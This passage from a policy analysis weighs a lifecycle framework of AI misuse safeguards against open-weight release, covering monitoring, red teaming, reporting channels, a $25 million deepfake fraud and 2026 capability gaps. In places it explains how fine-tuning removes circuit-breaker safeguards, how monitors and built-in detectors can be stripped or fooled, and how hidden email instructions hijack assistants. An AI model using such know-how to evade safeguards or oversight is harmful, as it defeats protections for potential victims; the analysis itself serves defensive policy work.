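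Kangeter recommends whistleblower protection again at the deployment stage, with the same reasoning. Whistleblowers can reveal misuse that an organisation commits or tolerates, such as selling a surveillance tool to a government that persecutes dissidents. Protecting them helps much less against an anonymous fraudster, who has no colleagues at the developer to report the crime.

The EU has adopted part of the idea. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a model provider report violations of the AI Act anonymously. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally reports back on its actions within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected these whistleblowers from retaliation by their employers.

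That protection covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the law, warns that some member states may be late in applying it. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says the protection extends to people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco with an American contract probably wouldn't be covered, even when reporting a model that Europeans use. The EU tool also doesn't offer the rewards Kangeter wanted. Rewards could matter to someone who expects to lose a well-paid job whatever the law says.

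### Red teaming

Kangeter lists red teaming at the training stage and again at the application stage, in almost the same words. The repetition makes sense because the two tests can find different problems. A model that gives harmless answers on its own may become dangerous inside an application that lets it send emails or run code.

"A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction" does not specify what the simulated attackers should be allowed to do, which matters a great deal if a developer plans to publish the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data and circuit breaking worked about equally well against attacks that used only prompts. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text with nothing about biological threats in it. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Testers who only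 wrote prompts would have missed this difference, and an innocent user could have disabled circuit breaking by accident.

Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to test open-weight models against tampering as well as prompts. Tse and colleagues add that a developer should set a lower threshold for concern before releasing weights, since it can't rely on later controls to catch problems the testers missed. Deciding how low to set it is difficult, because a safeguard that survives every attack the testers try may still fail against a better one. O'Brien and colleagues say their own experiments have this limit and give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave.

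## Measures at and after release, and what open weights take away

Kangeter lists twelve entries under his last four stages, seven policy and five technical. They cover eleven different measures, because he puts misuse monitoring under both deployment and maintenance. The table's last column is an interpretation, since he discusses openness in general terms and doesn't sort the entries by whether they require the developer to control the model.

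| Measure | Stage | What it asks | Does it need the developer's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection (policy) | Deployment | Protect and reward people who report misuse within an organisation | No |
| Misuse monitoring (technical) | Deployment, maintenance | Use machine learning to detect intrusion or misuse and respond in real time | Yes |
| Anomaly detection (technical) | Deployment | Build detectors and alerts for unusual activity into the model's architecture | Yes |
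| Human oversight (policy) | Application | Require human control in applications, especially high-risk ones | No, but the application's builder must cooperate |
| Limits on use (technical) | Application | Developers and app stores forbid certain kinds of application | Mostly, though app stores can act alone |
| Red teaming (technical) | Application | Simulate misuse and fix what it reveals | Not for testing, but for fixing copies already in use |
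| Prosecution (policy) | User interaction | Charge people who commit crimes with AI under existing law | No |
| Reporting channels (policy) | Maintenance | Give people a clear way to report suspected fraud or misuse | No |
| Publicity (policy) | Maintenance | Make those channels widely known | No |
| Protection of people who report (policy) | Maintenance | Keep reports confidential and prevent retaliation | No |
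| Regular review (policy) | Maintenance | Update the channels as patterns of fraud change | No |

Four of the five technical entries depend wholly or mostly on the developer's control, and none of the seven policy entries does. Open weights therefore mainly remove the measures that could interrupt misuse while it is happening, and most of the remaining measures begin only when a person notices something wrong.

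### Watching a hosted model

Kangeter asks developers to watch deployed models for "signs of intrusion or misuse", which require different kinds of monitoring. Intrusion means someone has broken into the system, and a security team can look for it in server logs. Misuse often comes from a customer with a valid account, so the developer has to examine the customer's requests and the model's responses.

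One way to do this is to have a smaller model read the conversations and flag suspicious ones. This is difficult because nearly all customers are innocent. In an invented example, 100 conversations in a million are malicious, and the detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. A developer who closed every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers.

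Looking at whole accounts helps, since bulk requests for messages from a bank are harder to explain than a single request. Kangeter doesn't discuss error rates or say who should check the flags.

Anomaly detection has the same purpose as monitoring, and "A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction" doesn't explain how building it into the architecture would differ in practice. A detector inside a downloaded copy could still flag a dangerous request, but the alert would reach only the person who made the request, who could also remove the detector.

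### Applications, users and reports

Human oversight is meant to stop "fully autonomous malicious actions". It could work when an attacker takes over someone else's application, for example by hiding instructions in an email that an AI assistant reads. A person who has to approve each payment might catch the problem. But attackers who build their own application would oversee it themselves, so a duty of oversight won't restrain them.

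Kangeter labels limits on use as technical, although he would have app stores impose them through their terms of service. He claims only that they reduce misuse through "widely available commercial services". Developers can attach similar terms to open weights in a licence, but large companies have reason to comply and a fraud ring does not. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

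Anyone who builds an application on open weights can red-team it and fix their own product, but the fix doesn't reach other people's copies.

Police can pursue prosecution without waiting for new AI laws, but they have to find the criminal. A hosted model's account records may help them do so.

The four reporting entries don't specify who would run the channels or what the operators would do with a report. For a hosted model, the developer is an obvious recipient because it can close the account. For a downloaded model, a report is more useful to the police, a bank or a social media company. Reports could also show a developer what misuse its monitors missed, and IST later proposed something similar to NIST. Kangeter's regular review covers only the reporting channels, not whether the other measures work.

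### The argument on openness

Kangeter starts by noting that a developer can cut off a fraudster who uses a hosted model, but loses that power when it releases the weights. He concludes that developers of open models should focus on upstream measures, such as responsible data collection, red teaming before release, and transparency about how they build the model. He also expects the people who use and improve a fully open model to share the work of keeping it secure, although criminals don't have to install the fixes these users publish.

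The argument is right that upstream measures are the only ones a developer can still apply to open weights, but it is weaker in treating them as good substitutes for downstream ones. Data filtering does little against fraud and disinformation, and refusal training is easy to undo. For several of the misuses on Kangeter's list, then, an open model loses its downstream protection and gains nothing comparable upstream.

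He also overlooks control by companies other than the developer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. Many users of the larger models will rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor them much as a developer would. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues similarly that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Control by hosts is better than none, but it is weaker than a developer's because a determined attacker can look for a careless host or settle for a smaller model.

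### A $25 million video call

One of Kangeter's examples of fraud is a case that CNN reported in February 2024. A finance worker at a multinational firm paid $25 million to fraudsters who had used deepfake technology to pose as the firm's chief financial officer on a video call. Kangeter does not identify the tool, so the case can only illustrate what difference hosting might make.

| Measure | If the tool was hosted | If the criminals had downloaded it |
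|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and anomaly detection | Might flag a stranger's use of an executive's face or voice, and let the developer block the account | The developer sees nothing |
| Limits on use | The developer can ban impersonation and close accounts that break the rule | A licence can ban it, but the developer can't enforce the ban |
| Red teaming | Can reveal the danger, and the developer can add safeguards at any time | Helps only if the developer fixed the problem before the download and the criminals can't undo the fix |
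| Human oversight | Little help, because the fraudsters control the application | The same |
| Whistleblower protection | Little help, unless someone at the developer knew of the fraud | The same |
| Reporting channels | The developer can close the account and keep its records | Police and banks can act, but there is no account to close |
| Prosecution | Police can ask the developer for account records | Police have to rely on other evidence, such as the payments |

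Hosting would have given the developer only a poor chance to intervene. A company that makes training videos may also upload footage of an executive and ask for a realistic copy. The fraud depended on a single call, so it might not have produced the bulk activity that can reveal a phishing campaign. Requiring consent from the person whose face or voice a customer uploads would be a more direct safeguard, but Kangeter doesn't propose it.

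Upstream measures do little here either. A tool that can imitate a willing actor can probably imitate an executive too, so removing dangerous material from its training data wouldn't help. The simplest defence, a rule that staff confirm large transfers by phoning a number they already have, would have worked in both cases. Kangeter's 19 measures include no precautions of this kind for likely victims to take.

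### What developers have caught

Kangeter's best evidence for the value of keeping control over a model is OpenAI's removal of several influence operations in May 2024. OpenAI found groups based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel using its models to write social media comments, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, create images and debug code. OpenAI stopped them, which a developer could not have done if the groups had downloaded the model.

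This shows that a developer can find organised misuse, but it is harder to say how much harm OpenAI prevented. OpenAI itself said the groups had struggled to get real people to engage with their posts. The groups could also have moved to another model, including an open one.

A more serious case came in autumn 2025, when Anthropic disclosed the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself, according to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI and hacking by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Anthropic said that the attackers had used its hosted model, Claude, against about thirty targets and had broken into a few of them. It banned the accounts as it identified them. Monitoring ended the campaign, but only after some attacks had succeeded.

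Cases like these cannot show whether criminals misuse hosted models more than open ones, because a developer can count the abusive accounts it closes but nobody keeps a similar record for downloaded copies. Misuse of open weights is discovered mainly when investigators find traces of it after an attack.

An attack in South Korea may be an example. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing computer security, powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes weights but also offers a hosted service, so the attack supports Kangeter's argument only if the attacker used a downloaded copy of the model.

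### The case for openness

Kangeter accepts that openness has benefits. Outsiders can inspect an open model, work together on it and improve it quickly, which he thinks can lead to better safeguards. Businesses also value the lower cost, and the Business Software Alliance has told Congress that companies in many industries benefit (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Some supporters add that safety depends less on the model than on the whole system around it, including the application, its users and the defences of possible victims. The video-call fraud fits this view well, since a phone call could have stopped it.

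In July 2024, NTIA, which had cited Brammer in its request for public comments, recommended that the government not restrict the release of weights at that time. It judged that the evidence so far was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor open models by collecting and evaluating evidence of their risks, and to act if the risks became serious enough.

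This advice is compatible with Kangeter's argument, because he does not propose banning the release of weights. A release may still do more good than harm if its marginal risk is low. NTIA's approach therefore depends on someone measuring that risk, and the evidence has changed a great deal since 2024.

### How long hosting keeps a capability out of reach

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones on a single index of general ability. It takes an open model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

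The size of the gap depends partly on when one measures it. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and it fell further behind because a month passed. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found an average gap of four months for 2026 in a comparison earlier in the year. The true gap may be longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

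These figures put a rough limit on what misuse monitoring can achieve. A developer can deny a criminal access to its newest model, but within months the criminal can probably download one that is about as capable overall. Monitoring therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

In cybersecurity the delay seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate, which Epoch AI published in October. GLM-5.3 has 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models have 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro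 came out after this comparison, so the gap may have narrowed.

The House Homeland Security Committee is more alarmed. Its report cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, another name for Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier because of its hacking ability. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview still leads GLM-5.3 by 165 points to 160. Both findings can be right, because a model may match another at writing exploits but trail it across a wider set of tests. The committee adds that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing.

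In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use security fixes for the Firefox browser to build exploits. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious website was enough to let the attacker take files from a victim's computer.

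A six-month delay gives defenders little protection against this kind of attack, because each new fix reveals a new flaw to attackers. Defenders would do better to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. The delay helps more with old flaws, which defenders can find and repair with the best closed models before an equally capable open one appears.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker must still set up a website and get people to visit it. Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April, because there was little public evidence of new harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's release.

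Many serious software flaws then came to light in October. Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and said that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how companies maintain software. The flaws don't settle the matter, because people disclosed many of them so that others could fix them, and a count of disclosures doesn't show how many attacks followed or whether attackers used open models.

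### US policy in 2026

US policy now treats open models differently from Kangeter's proposal. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that allows the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies a plan for testing these models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the plan would leave out open models. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of US press reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the voluntary tests cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models could face testing later if they make a major advance. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the details.

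Kangeter would test open models before release because their developers can do little afterwards. The exemption may not matter much while American open models are about six months behind closed ones, since the government can test closed models of similar ability first. But testing a closed model with its safeguards in place doesn't show what an attacker could do after removing an open model's safeguards. The plan also leaves out Chinese models, which are the most capable open ones.

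Congress has focused on competition with China. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees also want an American open-weight programme. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

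Such a ban could protect the government from hidden faults in the models it uses, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one. An American model would pose the same problem unless its safeguards survived fine-tuning. Hedlin therefore wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers open their models in steps, and only as far as they can show is safe. It found no commonly adopted standard for that decision, so each developer still has to set its own.
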